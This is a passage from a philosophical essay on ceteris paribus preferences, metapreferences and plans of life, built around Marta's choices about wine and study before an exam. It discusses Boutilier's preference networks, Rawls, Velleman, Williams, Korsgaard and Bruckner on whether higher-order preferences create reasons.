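2. She prefers company when the drink is the same, so company and none ≻ alone and none.
3. Alone she prefers no wine, so alone and none ≻ alone and wine.

Together these comparisons give a complete order:

company and wine ≻ company and none ≻ alone and none ≻ alone and wine

Boutilier and colleagues derive an order of the same form for a diner who prefers fish soup to vegetable soup and whose choice between white and red wine depends on the soup. They find it somewhat surprising that so little information is enough to rank every outcome.

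Marta's order ranks an evening with company and no wine above an evening alone with no wine. The first gives her the company she wants but not the drink she wants in company, while the second gives her the drink she wants when alone but not the company. She never said that company matters more to her than having the right drink, but the order implies it. Boutilier and colleagues point out that a preference about a parent always has priority over a preference about the feature that depends on it.

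Marta may object that she finds parties unbearable without wine and would rather stay at home sober. In that case the order is wrong, but so is the first row of her table. She doesn't prefer company to being alone, all else being equal, because she prefers being alone when there is no wine. People who agree to a simple general preference may commit themselves to more than they notice.

To correct the table, Marta would have to make her preference about company depend on the drink, while her preference about the drink still depends on company. This sometimes produces a contradiction. Suppose she still prefers wine in company and no wine alone, but would rather be alone when she drinks, so that nobody sees her, and in company when she doesn't. She then prefers company with wine to company without wine, company without wine to being alone without wine, being alone without wine to being alone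 with wine, and being alone with wine to company with wine. Each preference sounds sensible, but no ranking satisfies all of them. Boutilier and colleagues prove that such a contradiction can't arise in a network without circular dependence.

Such a network also makes it easy to find the best outcome that is still possible. One gives each feature its best value, starting with the parents and then moving to the features that depend on them. If Marta's friends cancel, she can't have company, and the best remaining evening is the one without wine. Boutilier and colleagues describe a program that uses this procedure to display medical records. When a doctor enlarges part of one scan, the program finds the best way to show the other images and notes.

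The network doesn't distinguish the preferences Marta has from those she would like to have. She drinks most evenings, and if she often does so alone, her claim that she prefers no wine when alone may express a metapreference.

### Evenings that the statements leave unranked

Suppose Marta loses her taste for wine in company, so that she now prefers no wine wherever she is. Her preferences are simpler, but they no longer rank every evening. Company without wine is best and drinking alone is worst, while drinking in company and staying sober alone could rank in either order. These two evenings differ in both company and wine. Her statements compare only evenings that differ in one feature, and no chain of such comparisons connects the two.

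This gap matters only when Marta can't have the best evening, which is going out without drinking. If her friends are meeting for a wine tasting and she knows that she will drink if she goes, she has to choose between the two evenings that her preferences don't rank.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three kinds of gap in a person's preferences. Marta may have a definite ranking that she hasn't yet worked out but could discover by reflection. There may be several ways to complete her ranking, with nothing in her present attitudes to determine which she will arrive at. Or she may be unable to weigh the advantages of the two evenings against each other at all. The encyclopedia's examples of this last kind include a choice between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda.

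One way to fill a gap is to assign weights. If company is worth three points to Marta and sobriety two, drinking in company ranks above staying sober alone. But this requires her to know how much each feature is worth to her. Boutilier and colleagues also note that an additive ranking like this needs stronger assumptions than ceteris paribus preferences provide.

A metapreference can settle the matter with less information. Suppose that, until her exam, Marta wants her wish to stay sober to take priority over her wish for company whenever the two conflict. Then she should rank being sober and alone above drinking in company. She doesn't need to know how much an evening with her friends is worth, only which wish should take priority. This can work even if she has no common measure for the two wishes, but not if she can't say which should take priority.

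Logicians represent such priorities as an ordered list of properties, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a priority base. It works like the ranked criteria in Moldau's model. If Marta put sobriety above company, the list would rank all four of her evenings. After the exam she could put company above sobriety, and the two middle evenings would change places.

The list represents only the effect of a metapreference, because one of Frankfurt's wantons could have the same list without having any view about his desires.

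Marta's metapreference has its own "other things being equal" clause. She may generally want sobriety to prevail over company, but make an exception for a friend who has just lost his job and asks her to meet him at the bar. So a metapreference can settle a conflict between two general preferences, but she still has to decide which exceptions to allow. She would need more than one such rule to order her aims over a whole life.

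### What belongs in the clause?

With the logic of ceteris paribus preferences, we can work out what follows once someone has chosen the conditions, but not which conditions to choose. Suppose Marta goes on drinking most evenings and always explains that other things weren't equal. She was tired on Monday, a practice test went badly on Tuesday, and it rained on Wednesday. No two evenings are exactly alike, so she can always find an explanation. If we accept them all, nothing she does could count against her claim that she prefers not to drink.

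Smith (2007), in *Ceteris Paribus Conditionals and Comparative Normalcy*, observes that scientists often rely on statements with "other things being equal" clauses, while philosophers tend to distrust them. Van Benthem and colleagues mention a dispute between Stephen Schiffer and Jerry Fodor about psychological laws, in which Fodor argued that sciences such as psychology can't explain anything without such clauses. General statements of preference need the clause too, because almost all of them would be false without it.

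The formal definition helps show what goes wrong when the clause covers too much. Suppose Marta includes the amount of alcohol in her blood at bedtime among the conditions to hold equal. An evening with wine and an evening without it will then never agree on all the conditions, so there are no pairs to compare. Since a preference is true if it holds in every such pair, her preference for no wine and the opposite preference are both true, and her preference has no content.

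A list can also be too long, less obviously, if it includes the effects that are the reason for the preference. Von Wright distinguished intrinsic preferences, which rest only on liking, from extrinsic ones, which rest on a reason. In his example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, someone prefers claret to hock because it is better for her health. If we hold her health equal, we remove her reason for preferring the claret. Marta prefers not to drink because she wants a clear head for studying. If we compare only evenings after which her head is equally clear, she may well prefer the wine.

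Part of the answer is that the conditions to hold equal should be things Marta cares about for other reasons, such as her sister's feelings, and needn't include every fact about the world. Hansson's *What is ceteris paribus preference?* (1996) starts from "contextually complete" alternatives instead of complete possible worlds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, smaller alternatives that cover only the aspects under consideration are more realistic because people can't deliberate about fully specified worlds. Marta's alternatives might specify who is present, whether she has an exam the next day and whether anyone would be hurt if she refused, but they needn't specify the weather unless she cares about it.

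But the context doesn't always determine the list, and Marta could claim after the fact that she had cared about the rain. The best safeguard is to count an excuse as evidence of her preferences only if it also has consequences in other situations. If her sister's feelings excuse the toast, Marta should prefer the alcohol-free drink when her sister wouldn't notice the difference. She should also accept that a friend's feelings could excuse a glass at dinner, or explain why they matter less. Rain excuses Wednesday's glass only if she would have preferred not to drink had it been dry.

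The "all else normal" reading also requires exceptions to be rare. If Marta is tired on twenty evenings out of thirty, being tired is normal for her and can't excuse the wine. She should then restate her preference as conditional, with tiredness as another parent of drink in her network. "I prefer not to drink unless I'm tired" is less impressive than "I prefer not to drink", but it is more accurate and easier to test.

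These requirements don't produce a complete list of exceptions in advance. Marta may meet a situation she hadn't thought of and reasonably decide that it should be an exception. She can add it to the clause as long as she also applies the new clause to her other evenings, including those on which it doesn't excuse her. Her choices alone may not show whether she has done this honestly, since she may drink against her own preference, but her answers about cases that haven't happened yet would give some evidence.

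## Assembling a plan of life

Marta settles a conflict between two of her wishes when she decides to put sobriety ahead of company until her exam. But she also wants a licence, enough money, her sister's affection and an occasional lazy evening, which all compete for her time. To manage them together she needs a plan of life, a long-term ordering of her aims that determines which take priority when they conflict.

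Mintoff (2009) uses a triathlon to explain how several aims can become one plan. Someone who swims two kilometres, cycles fifty and runs ten is completing a triathlon, rather than just doing three things in a row, if he paces each stage with the other two in mind so that he finishes all three in good time. Mintoff thinks a career and a family can form a single larger aim in the same way, though success at them can't be measured by a finishing time. The person decides how far to pursue each, given what the other requires, and revises the decision when something important changes.

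### Thirty evenings

Suppose Marta has thirty evenings left before her exam and spends each of them either studying or drinking wine. Suppose also that passing is worth 100 to her and an evening of wine is worth 1. Her chance of passing is 0.9 if she studies on at least twenty evenings and 0.3 otherwise.

| Evenings of study | Expected value of the exam | Value of the wine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
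| 0 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| 1 | 30 | 29 | 59 |
| 19 | 30 | 11 | 41 |
| 20 | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| 30 | 90 | 0 | 90 |

If Marta considers Monday by itself, she will choose wine. One evening of study doesn't change her chance of passing, and she would have to give up the wine. The same is true of every other evening. If she decides each evening this way, she ends up with 60 when she could have had 100. Her mistake is to treat the other evenings as already settled, although she will decide how to spend them too.

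The plan leaves room for ten evenings of wine, so "one more glass won't matter" can be true ten times. The eleventh evening may feel no different, but if she drinks then too, she loses at least 40, because she can no longer fit in twenty evenings of study. The loss is 40 if she hasn't studied at all and drinks on every remaining evening, and 59 if she has already studied on nineteen.

The table also shows that a half-hearted attempt can be worse than none, because nineteen evenings of study give Marta the worst result of all. So before she starts, she should consider how likely she is to finish. Suppose that if she fails, she gives up after nineteen evenings. Starting is still better than not studying if her chance of finishing is more than 19/59, or about 32 per cent, so she can be right to try even if she has serious doubts about her willpower.

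### Rules for choosing between plans

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, holds that a person's good consists in successfully carrying out a rational plan of life. He gives several principles for comparing plans. Under the principle of effective means, if two plans have the same aim, one should choose the one that achieves it with the fewest means. Under the principle of inclusiveness, one should prefer a plan that would achieve all the aims of another plan and at least one more. Under the principle of greater likelihood, one should prefer a plan that gives some aims a better chance of success and none of them a worse one.

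Marta could study on any number of evenings from zero to thirty, which makes thirty-one plans. These principles rule out all but two. Studying on twenty evenings is better than studying on more, because she has the same chance of passing and gets more wine. Studying on none is better than studying on one to nineteen, for the same reason. The principles can't rank the two remaining plans, because studying on twenty evenings gives her a better chance of passing and studying on none gives her more wine.

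Rawls expected such cases, and thought that a person should choose among the remaining plans with what he called deliberative rationality. The best plan for Marta is the one she would choose if she knew all the relevant facts and reflected carefully on what it would be like to carry out each plan and which would best fulfil her more fundamental desires. Rawls thought that people should stop reflecting when a better plan would no longer be worth the time and effort of finding it.

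Miguel Márquez quotes a more definite rule for conflicts from page 95 of Bayón's book. Bayón arranges desires in lines, where each desire serves the next. Marta wants to study so that she can pass, and she wants to pass so that she can earn her living as a driver. Within a line, the further aim takes priority over the intermediate one. If she wants to finish a chapter tonight, but a practice test would do more for her chance of passing, she should take the practice test. When desires from different lines conflict, she should favour the one that serves the weightier final aim. If earning a living matters more to her than pleasant evenings, she should study.

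Taken literally, the second part of the rule demands too much. Suppose that each evening of study after the twentieth raised Marta's chance of passing by a tenth of a percentage point. The extra studying would be worth 0.1 and the wine 1, but Marta would still have to study on all thirty evenings because studying serves the weightier aim. Miguel Márquez also describes the rational choice as the one that brings the greatest benefit to the whole set of desires. This principle is better because the choice then depends on how much an evening contributes to an aim as well as how much the aim matters.

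Neither the rule nor the arithmetic requires preferences about preferences. One of Frankfurt's wantons could add up the figures and choose the same plan as Marta. The higher-order preference matters more when Marta has to keep to the plan, since each evening the wine is in the kitchen and the exam is weeks away. If she wants her wish to study to prevail, she has some reason to resist the wine, however strong the two wishes are that night.

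Miguel Márquez discusses someone who plans to become a taxi driver but dislikes studying and would rather do sport than prepare for the exam. She thinks his plan may be incoherent, one of the defects Bayón lists, because he wants to drive a taxi without learning to drive or getting a permit. Or his stronger interest may be in sport, in which case he should reconsider the plan.

A third possibility is that, like Marta, on any given evening he would rather do something else than study, but he would still rather have a month with twenty evenings of study than a month with none. In that case his plan is coherent and he does want to drive a taxi, but he is choosing one evening at a time. He might find that ten evenings of sport are enough. Before he gives up on the taxi, he should ask which whole month he would rather have. If he would still choose thirty evenings of sport, knowing how they would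 affect his chance of passing, then Miguel Márquez's second explanation is right.

Few people make such calculations. Nobody can foresee everything they might come to want, and Miguel Márquez follows Bayón in thinking that most people rely on maxims of experience learned from the people around them. A simple maxim can work well. If Marta studies from Monday to Friday and drinks only at weekends, she will reach twenty evenings within four weeks without having to count them or keep track of which glass is the eleventh.

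### Do tomorrow's reasons count today?

The calculation gives the exam its full weight even though it is a month away. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel defended this kind of impartiality between times in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). He argued that if someone will have a reason to want something later, she has a reason to prepare for it now, even if she has no desire to now. He thought that someone who denies this fails to see the present as just one time among others in her life.

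The British philosopher Derek Parfit disputed this in *Reasons and Persons*. According to what he called the present-aim theory, a person has most reason to do whatever would best achieve the aims she has now. Parfit used the theory to challenge people who think it is rational to pursue only one's own interests. Such a person may say that other people's aims give her no reason to act, because they aren't hers. But then it seems that the aims she will have next year give her no reason to act now, because they aren't hers *now*. She would have to explain why it matters whose aim it is but not when she has it.

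Nagel's view and the present-aim theory usually support the same choices, because most people already care about their future. Marta wants the licence now, so she has a reason to study on either view. But suppose she has no interest in driving a taxi now and knows she will badly want a licence next year, when her savings run out. She still has a reason to study tonight on Nagel's view, but on the simplest version of the present-aim theory she has one only if studying would serve something she already wants, such as not being poor next year. Parfit also considered a critical version, on which some patterns of concern are irrational in themselves, such as caring about future pain unless it will come on a Tuesday. A defender of this version could criticise Marta if she didn't care about next year at all.

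People can also disagree with their future selves. In *Preference Change*, Strohmaier and Messerli imagine a man named Luke who values his working life and resents that he will one day prefer to retire and go fishing. He might even save less money so that his older self can't afford to retire. On the simplest present-aim theory this may be rational, and I suspect many people would count that against the theory.

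The metapreference account is closer to Parfit's theory than it may seem, because Marta's plan, though it may cover the next forty years, is still her present plan. If prudential reasons come only from what people now prefer about their desires, someone who has never thought about old age has no prudential reason to save for it. To avoid this result, the account would have to include preferences that people will have later, as in the proposed repair for the father who dies to pay for his sons' college. Including them seems right for ordinary cases of saving and studying, but it is harder to do when the person's later preferences depend on which plan she chooses.

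### Plans that change the planner

The American philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if people can learn what it is like only by having it and it also changes their core preferences. One of her main examples is having a first child. As Strohmaier and Messerli reconstruct her argument, people who want to choose rationally must estimate how good each outcome would be for them. Paul thinks this would require imagining parenthood from the inside, which they can't do until they are parents, so they can't work out whether having a child would be better for them than remaining childless. She suggests that they ask instead whether they want to discover what parenthood is like.

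Other philosophers doubt that this ignorance makes ordinary planning impossible. Richard Pettigrew suggests using other people's reports. If 40 per cent of similar parents put the value of having children at 2 and the other 60 per cent put it at 4, the expected value is 3.2. Kevin Reuter and Michael Messerli point out that what parenthood feels like is only one consideration. In an example from Strohmaier and Messerli, a partner's wishes count for 40 per cent of the decision, money for 35 per cent and the experience of parenthood for 25 per cent. The partner wants a child and money favours neither side, so having a child scores 0.575 before the experience is counted. Not having one scores 0.175, and would rise only to 0.425 if the experience counted entirely against having a child. The experience therefore has too little weight to change the result.

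When Reuter and Messerli asked people how much each consideration mattered to them, parents and non-parents gave fairly similar answers. Critics replied that people may give little weight to the experience just because they find it hard to assess. In any case, this approach helps only when the unknown part doesn't matter too much.

Even someone who could foresee her future preferences would have to decide which preferences to follow. Strohmaier and Messerli describe Anne, who would now rather travel than settle down with a baby but would probably prefer the settled life if she had a baby. Edna Ullmann-Margalit answers that Anne should consult her higher-order preferences and ask whether she wants to be the person who prefers to travel or the one who prefers to settle down.

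The metapreference account would naturally give this answer, but Strohmaier and Messerli raise two objections to it. First, a preference with higher-order backing doesn't always lead to a better life. Anne might want to be the kind of person who wants a baby, have one and be miserable. They cite evidence that parents' life satisfaction falls on average and stays below its earlier level for several years. Second, Anne's higher-order preferences may also change, so she would still have to choose between her present and future ones.

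Pettigrew proposes that Anne should take a weighted average of the values that her past, present and future selves give to each option. Strohmaier and Messerli illustrate this with the following figures:

| Anne's self | Weight | Settling down | Travelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past | 0.1 | 2 | 1 |
| Present | 0.6 | 1 | 2 |
| Future | 0.3 | 2 | 1 |

Settling down scores 1.4 and travelling scores 1.6, so Anne should travel. With these values, the option her present self prefers wins whenever that self has more than half of the weight. But suppose a second possible future Anne would value settling down at 5 and travelling at 1. If the two future selves share the weight of 0.3 equally, settling down rises to 1.85 and wins.

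Much therefore depends on the weights. Pettigrew gives more weight to selves who share more of Anne's present values and memories, and some weight to her past self, whose sacrifices she now benefits from. These considerations seem sensible, but they don't yield exact numbers, so Anne could probably defend weights that favour either choice.

In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, Voorhoeve raises a related problem about how well off a person is. He considers a struggling artist who could become a successful banker and would come to love banking. The artist has what Voorhoeve calls extended preferences, which rank combinations of a situation and a set of preferences. On a scale from 0 for the worst combination to 1 for the best, the artist gives his present life 0.8, meaning he would be equally happy to keep it or accept a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of the best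 combination and a 20 per cent chance of the worst. He gives life as a contented banker only 0.3, because he doesn't want to become someone who cares nothing for art. If he became a banker, however, he would give that life 1.

If we judge each life by the preferences the man has while living it, becoming a banker raises his welfare from 0.8 to 1, but we ignore his wish to go on caring about art. If we judge both lives by his present preferences, becoming a banker lowers his welfare to 0.3, but we assess a happy banker by values he no longer holds. Averaging over time also has problems. If he has been an artist for thirty years and a banker for ten, an average weighted by years could imply that evening classes to revive his taste for art would benefit him, even if he sees no point in them.

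Voorhoeve sets aside preference changes that result from coercion, oppression, unduly limiting circumstances or the subversion of a person's ability to think. He concludes that preference satisfaction is an inadequate public measure of welfare. He suggests measuring welfare by a list of goods that people with different values can recognise, such as health, leisure and the means to develop the values they want to have.

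This is a serious problem for the metapreference account, since extended preferences include preferences about preferences. But it doesn't affect every plan. If Marta drinks less for a year, loses her craving and is glad to be rid of it, she wants the change now and will endorse it later, so her present and later preferences give the same result. If she carries on drinking, she may lose her wish to stop and be content. A defender of the account must then decide whether her earlier or later preferences determine her interest, and can't do so by appealing to her preferences about preferences, because those have changed.

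### Can we add up a life?

The thirty-evening calculation assumes that the value of Marta's month is the value of the exam plus the value of each evening of wine. In *Well-Being and Time*, the philosopher David Velleman argues that we can't work out the value of a whole life this way. He compares two lives. One starts with a deprived childhood and gets steadily better, ending in a happy retirement. The other starts with a blissful childhood and gets steadily worse, ending in misery. Even if the moments of each life add up to the same total well-being, Velleman expects most people to think the improving life is better.

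Velleman doubts that people think this only because they assume adults' joys and sorrows are more intense than children's. He thinks people would say they simply prefer a life that gets better to one that gets worse. He also points out that if the value of a life were a sum, a happy childhood would be like money in the bank, and we could say that a boy of fifteen who had one was already years ahead, but few people think about a life this way.

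Velleman disagrees with the American philosopher Michael Slote's suggestion that good things simply count for more when they come later. If a politician could choose only whether to have ten successful years in his thirties or in his fifties, he might well be indifferent, but he would care whether they were the reward for a long struggle or the start of a decline. He might also prefer winning an election after years of work to winning the lottery and retiring, even if the two made him equally happy, because only the election would show that his work had been worthwhile.

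Velleman also compares two people who each spend ten years in an unhappy marriage. One divorces and is happy with someone else, while the other becomes just as happy with the same partner. Velleman thinks the second life may be better, because the bad years led to something. A desire theorist could reply that the second person got what she had wanted all along. So Velleman supposes that she had also wanted, just as strongly, to start again with someone else, but had never acted on that desire. Each ending then fulfils one of her old desires and frustrates the other, but he still prefers the ending in which her efforts succeed.

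These examples are persuasive. He admits that some readers may not share his preferences, but he needs only the weaker claim that it makes sense to have them. But the examples don't show that someone should persist with a bad marriage to redeem the years already spent on it. In the example, both marriages turn out equally happy, which nobody could know in the tenth year.

If Velleman is right, prudence requires more than being impartial between present and future pleasures. Someone could balance her good moments perfectly and still be imprudent, because she had never considered what kind of life they made up. This supports judging Marta's plan as a whole. A licence she earned by studying might improve her life more than one she got through a clerical error, even if she enjoyed every day of driving just as much either way.

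But Velleman's view doesn't quite support the metapreference account. On that account, earning the licence is better for Marta only if she prefers a life in which she earns it. Velleman thinks the story of rewarded effort makes it valuable, and he doesn't reduce this value to getting what one wants. The two views would disagree about whether earning the licence is better for someone who would be just as happy to get it through the clerical error.

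### The case against planning a life

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to plan one's life at all. Charles Larmore, an American philosopher whom Mintoff quotes, calls the idea "false to the human condition", partly because people discover what is valuable as they go along. A plan rests on what a person has already experienced, so it is bound to leave out goods she doesn't yet know about. Larmore also thinks being surprised by such a good is part of what makes life worth living.

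Mintoff replies that a plan can be stable without being final. Someone who has settled on a plan doesn't constantly reconsider it, but she can still do so when she learns something important. He gives less weight to surprises, because discovering a new good late in life may be frustrating if there is no time left to pursue it, and it would often have been better to know about it from the start.

Mintoff addresses the worry that people can't know in advance what they will value. He answers that they can start with ready-made patterns of life and adapt them, see how such lives turn out for their friends and relatives, and rely to some extent on values they learned from their parents and their society. He calls this conservative reflection. It works well for Marta, who can ask taxi drivers what the job is like, but less well for someone whose society offers no life that would suit her, or whose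 parents taught her to be ashamed of what would make her happy.

Slote objects that love is essential to a good life but is largely beyond our control, so it can't be part of a plan. In reply, Mintoff compares a person's plan to a father who watches his daughter eat sweets. She eats them because she likes the taste, and her father's concern for her health plays no part in her thinking. But he would stop her if they were going to harm her. Similarly, a person can love someone without thinking about her own plan of life, and still be prepared to end the relationship if it would ruin everything else she cares about.

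Mintoff's comparison also shows how a metapreference can guide someone without her thinking about it. On one of her ten free evenings, Marta can drink wine simply because she enjoys it. Her plan guides her only in that she would stop if drinking threatened her twenty evenings of study.

Slote has a stronger objection to planning too early. He describes an academic who doesn't know whether she will get a permanent post in the city where her husband works. If she decides now that she would leave the city for her career, she may begin to withdraw from her husband, and if she decides she would stay, she may put less effort into her work. Either decision could harm something she hopes to keep. Mintoff accepts that premature plans can be a sign of weakness, but he denies that this discredits the wish to take charge of one's life. That seems right, though it means a good planner must also know which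 questions to leave open.

Mintoff admits that some people can do well without a plan. An easy-going man may drift into a job and a marriage that suit him perfectly, but Mintoff thinks it would be unwise to count on such luck. He also limits his advice to people who are capable of choosing, have real options and live in a fairly stable society. For someone in extreme poverty or social upheaval, it may be wiser to deal with events as they come.

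This limit matters for Bayón's description of an interest as part of a structure such as a plan of life. A refugee who can't plan beyond next week still has interests, and they may be more urgent than Marta's. The refugee can also have preferences about her own desires, such as wanting her concern for her children to prevail over her wish to give up. If having interests required a long-term plan, the people with the least control over their lives would have the fewest interests.

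## Deciding whether a believed interest is a reason to act

Marta plans to study on twenty evenings before her exam, and she believes that keeping to the plan is in her interest. Tonight she is tired, and there is an open bottle in the kitchen. If her belief alone gives her a reason not to drink, she has that reason even if keeping to the plan isn't in her interest. If only facts about her interests can give her a reason, she may be wrong to think she has one.

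### Marta's belief and the facts

The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. Williams thought it more natural to say that the man has no reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, although he thinks he has. The man's belief would explain why he drank the petrol, but it wouldn't count in favour of drinking it.

The facts can also give people reasons they don't know about. In *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Practical Reason*, Sylvan and Chang give the example of a patient whose dentist tells her that the tissue inside her tooth is inflamed and that she needs a root canal. The inflammation is a reason to have the operation, and presumably it was one before the dentist found it.

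If wine does not harm Marta's memory, believing that it does gives her no reason to abstain, but the belief still affects whether she is acting rationally. If she is convinced that a glass tonight will make her fail the exam, thinks the exam is far more important, and drinks the wine anyway, she is being irrational even if the wine is harmless.

A false belief can also give someone a reason through its effects. If Marta would lie awake reproaching herself after a glass of wine, she has a reason not to drink it. But she could avoid the reproach just as well by finding out that wine is harmless, so this reason doesn't show that she was right about her interest.

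The metapreference account makes it harder to separate Marta's belief about her interest from the fact of the matter, because it holds that her interest depends on what she prefers. She can still be wrong about the wine or the exam, or about her own preferences. For instance, she may say she wants her wish to study to prevail, but say so only because her sister expects it of her. If she has made neither mistake, does her preference about her desires give her a reason to act?

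### Reasons and motivation

Immanuel Kant thought that knowing an act is right gives a person a reason to do it, whatever she wants. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Williams, Bernard Arthur Owen (1929–2003)* (1998) contrasts this with Williams's view that a reason must connect with some motivation the person already has. Williams called reasons that meet this condition internal and the rest external, and he doubted that anyone has external reasons.

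Williams's argument begins with the idea that a reason must be able to explain why someone acts. Only something that motivates a person can explain what she does intentionally. So a consideration that couldn't motivate her, however well she thought about it, isn't a reason for her.

This condition is less strict than it sounds. Ortiz (2016) explains in *Internismo y razones para actuar* that a person has an internal reason if she has a suitable motive or could reach one by sound deliberation from the motives she has. These include her projects and ways of evaluating things as well as her desires. Deliberation includes finding means to an end, thinking of new alternatives and making a vague project more definite. Williams allowed that a reason may fail to move someone simply because she hasn't used her imagination enough.

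So Marta can have a reason to abstain even on an evening when drinking less doesn't appeal to her. If she pictured taking tomorrow's practice test with a hangover, she might want to abstain, and this new motive would come from her existing wish for the licence. But a doctor might tell a man that he has a reason to stop drinking when the man cares nothing for his health or for anything good health would help him do. Williams would say that the doctor's statement is false unless the man could become motivated to stop by deliberating from something he does care about. Williams suspected that people who make such statements are often just hoping that this is possible.

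Ortiz asks whether such a broad notion of deliberation makes the idea of a reason too vague. Williams accepted the vagueness because he thought what people have reason to do is often vague. That is a fair answer for long-term projects, but it doesn't help the doctor decide whether his patient has a reason.

The metapreference account easily meets Williams's condition, since Marta's preference about her desires is one of her motivations. Her craving for wine meets it too. The condition rules out some supposed reasons, but it doesn't determine which of a person's motivations give her reasons or how to weigh them against each other.

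### Does endorsement create reasons?

The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that a desire gives a person a reason to act only if she endorses it on reflection. People can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it. The desire itself can't settle the question, because it is what they are questioning. They answer by considering whether acting on it fits a conception of themselves that they value, such as being someone's friend or a good teacher. Marta's wish to study gives her a reason if she endorses it as someone making an independent life for herself, while her craving doesn't give her one.

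The philosophers T. M. Scanlon and Derek Parfit think this gets the order wrong. When Marta steps back, she thinks mainly about the job, the income and the mornings after drinking, rather than her own attitudes, and asks whether the licence is worth the effort. If it is, the facts that make it so were reasons before she endorsed her wish to study, and endorsing that wish wouldn't make the licence worth the effort without them. Parfit argued that everyone has a reason to avoid future agony, even someone who has thought carefully about it and has no desire to avoid it. On this view no desire creates reasons, whether it is about wine or about another desire.

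Korsgaard agrees with Scanlon and Parfit that mere desires don't generate reasons. Sylvan and Chang explain that the three disagree about whether reasons need a further explanation. Scanlon and Parfit hold that reasons can't be explained in terms of motivation, or in any other terms that don't already involve reasons. Korsgaard's best reply is that this doesn't help someone who asks why she must do what she has reason to do. Korsgaard instead explains reasons by appealing to principles that anyone must follow to act and deliberate at all. She can add that endorsement has to respect these principles, so people can't create reasons merely by approving of their own whims.

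Scanlon and Parfit can reply that every explanation stops somewhere, and that "it would be agony" is a better place to stop than a theory of what it takes to be an agent. A sceptic who asks why she should care about agony can equally ask why she should care about being an agent. It's also unclear how much Korsgaard's principles rule out. Rawls's grass-counter harms nobody and may pursue his aim consistently. If he has a reason to keep counting, it seems to come from his endorsement alone, and someone who doubted he had one will still doubt it.

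Frankfurt's later work is closer to Korsgaard on this point, though he appeals to love where she appeals to reflection. Ortiz quotes his claim that love is itself a source of reasons for the person who loves. A father's love for his daughter makes her needs reasons for him, and that love doesn't depend on his judging her more valuable than other children. Ortiz thinks this is only partly right, because people who love someone also recognise value in that person. He adds that how someone ranks the people and things he loves may differ from how he ought to rank them. If so, Marta could be wrong to want her love of company to prevail over her love for her sister.

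Followers of David Hume reject the assumption that Korsgaard, Scanlon and Parfit share. On Mark Schroeder's version of their view, which Sylvan and Chang describe, a person has a reason to do something because it would help fulfil one of her desires. This fits well with the idea that only the natural world exists, since desires are natural facts. But it gives Marta's craving the same sort of standing as her preference about that craving. Critics also doubt that it can explain why people should look after their own future.

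A mixed view seems better than any of these. Worsnip, in *Eliminating Prudential Reasons*, describes walking for twenty minutes through howling wind and rain to buy his daughter a hot chocolate. Morality doesn't require this, and the walk may leave him worse off on balance, even counting the pleasure of seeing her happy. But it is reasonable if he cares most about making her happy. If he cared more that day about staying dry, going out would be some kind of mistake. Worsnip concludes that people's aims can give them reasons, though he thinks they also have moral reasons that don't depend on their aims.

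Ruth Chang, whom Worsnip follows here, holds that commitments can create reasons beyond those that come from the value of the options. Suppose Marta can become a nurse or a taxi driver, and neither career is clearly better. If she commits to driving, she gains a reason to learn street names rather than anatomy. Her preference about her desires can matter in this way without making a worthless aim worthwhile.

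Worsnip's argument also raises the question of whether such reasons are really prudential. He denies that a person's own good gives her reasons in any special way. Introductory philosophy courses, he notes, often ask "why be moral?" but not "why be prudent?", as if everyone knew that a person's own good gives her reasons. If it did so in a special way, she would be making a mistake whenever she gave her own good no more weight than its moral importance warranted. Worsnip thinks people may give their own good extra weight if they want to, but needn't. If Marta spends an evening with her sick neighbour, although studying would have benefited her as much as the visit benefits him, she seems to have made no mistake.

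This is consistent with the metapreference account, which makes Marta's prudential reasons depend on what she prefers. But it is then hard to explain what is special about those reasons. If she wants her concern for her neighbour to prevail over her wish to study, that preference gives her a reason in the same way. "Prudential" would then describe what some of her aims are about, not a separate source of reasons.

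### Does a higher-order preference carry more weight?

Even if endorsement can create reasons, it doesn't follow that a preference about preferences should override the preferences it conflicts with. The philosopher Alfred Mele suggested in 1992 that a theory of decision might let higher-order preferences override competing lower-order ones. On such a theory, if Marta prefers to drink wine but wishes she preferred not to, she ought to abstain.

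The philosopher Donald Bruckner argued against this in 2011. One of his examples is Kara, who prefers saving her money now to spending it now, but would prefer to prefer spending. To fill in the story, suppose she will need the money when she is old, but her friends spend freely and she wishes she were more like them. If higher-order preferences trumped lower-order ones, Kara ought to spend. But her wish to be a different sort of person doesn't seem to make it sensible to spend her savings.

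In the usual case, such as Frankfurt's unwilling addict, the higher-order preference is also the wiser one. Such cases make the trumping view attractive, but they don't show whether the higher-order preference should win because of its order or because it is wise. In Kara's case the lower-order preference is the wiser one, and wisdom seems to matter more than order.

The philosopher Luc Bovens suggested that Kara might not prefer to be a spender once she has considered everything. Bruckner agrees that her preference carries little force, but his explanation is that she has only a second-order preference, without a fully reflective judgement about whether the first-order preference is a good one to have. He also points out that Mele denies that higher-order desires are decisive judgements about what is best, which is hard to reconcile with letting them override other preferences.

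Bruckner also rejects the more moderate view that a second-order preference somewhat strengthens the case for acting on the first-order preference it favours. On that view, Kara's wish wouldn't be decisive, but it would give her somewhat more reason to spend. One problem is that this can count the same consideration twice. If a contented saver is glad to be a saver because saving will keep her safe in old age, her safety is already a reason to make each deposit, and her gladness doesn't make the next deposit more useful.

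Bruckner's own view is that second-order preferences matter only for acts that change or maintain first-order preferences. He proposes including them in the person's ordinary ranking of outcomes. This needs some care. If we simply turned Kara's second-order preference into a preference for spending over saving, she would prefer each to the other, which is a contradiction. We can avoid this by treating what she prefers as one feature of the outcome. Here are some invented values:

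| Kara's preference | She spends | She saves |
|---|---|---|
| She prefers saving, as she does now | 3 | 8 |
| She prefers spending, as she would like to | 10 | 2 |

As long as Kara prefers saving, she should save, because saving gives her 8 and spending would give her only 3. But she would be even better off if she came to prefer spending and spent, so she has a reason to try to change her preference if the burden of changing is less than 2. She might try seeing more of her carefree friends.

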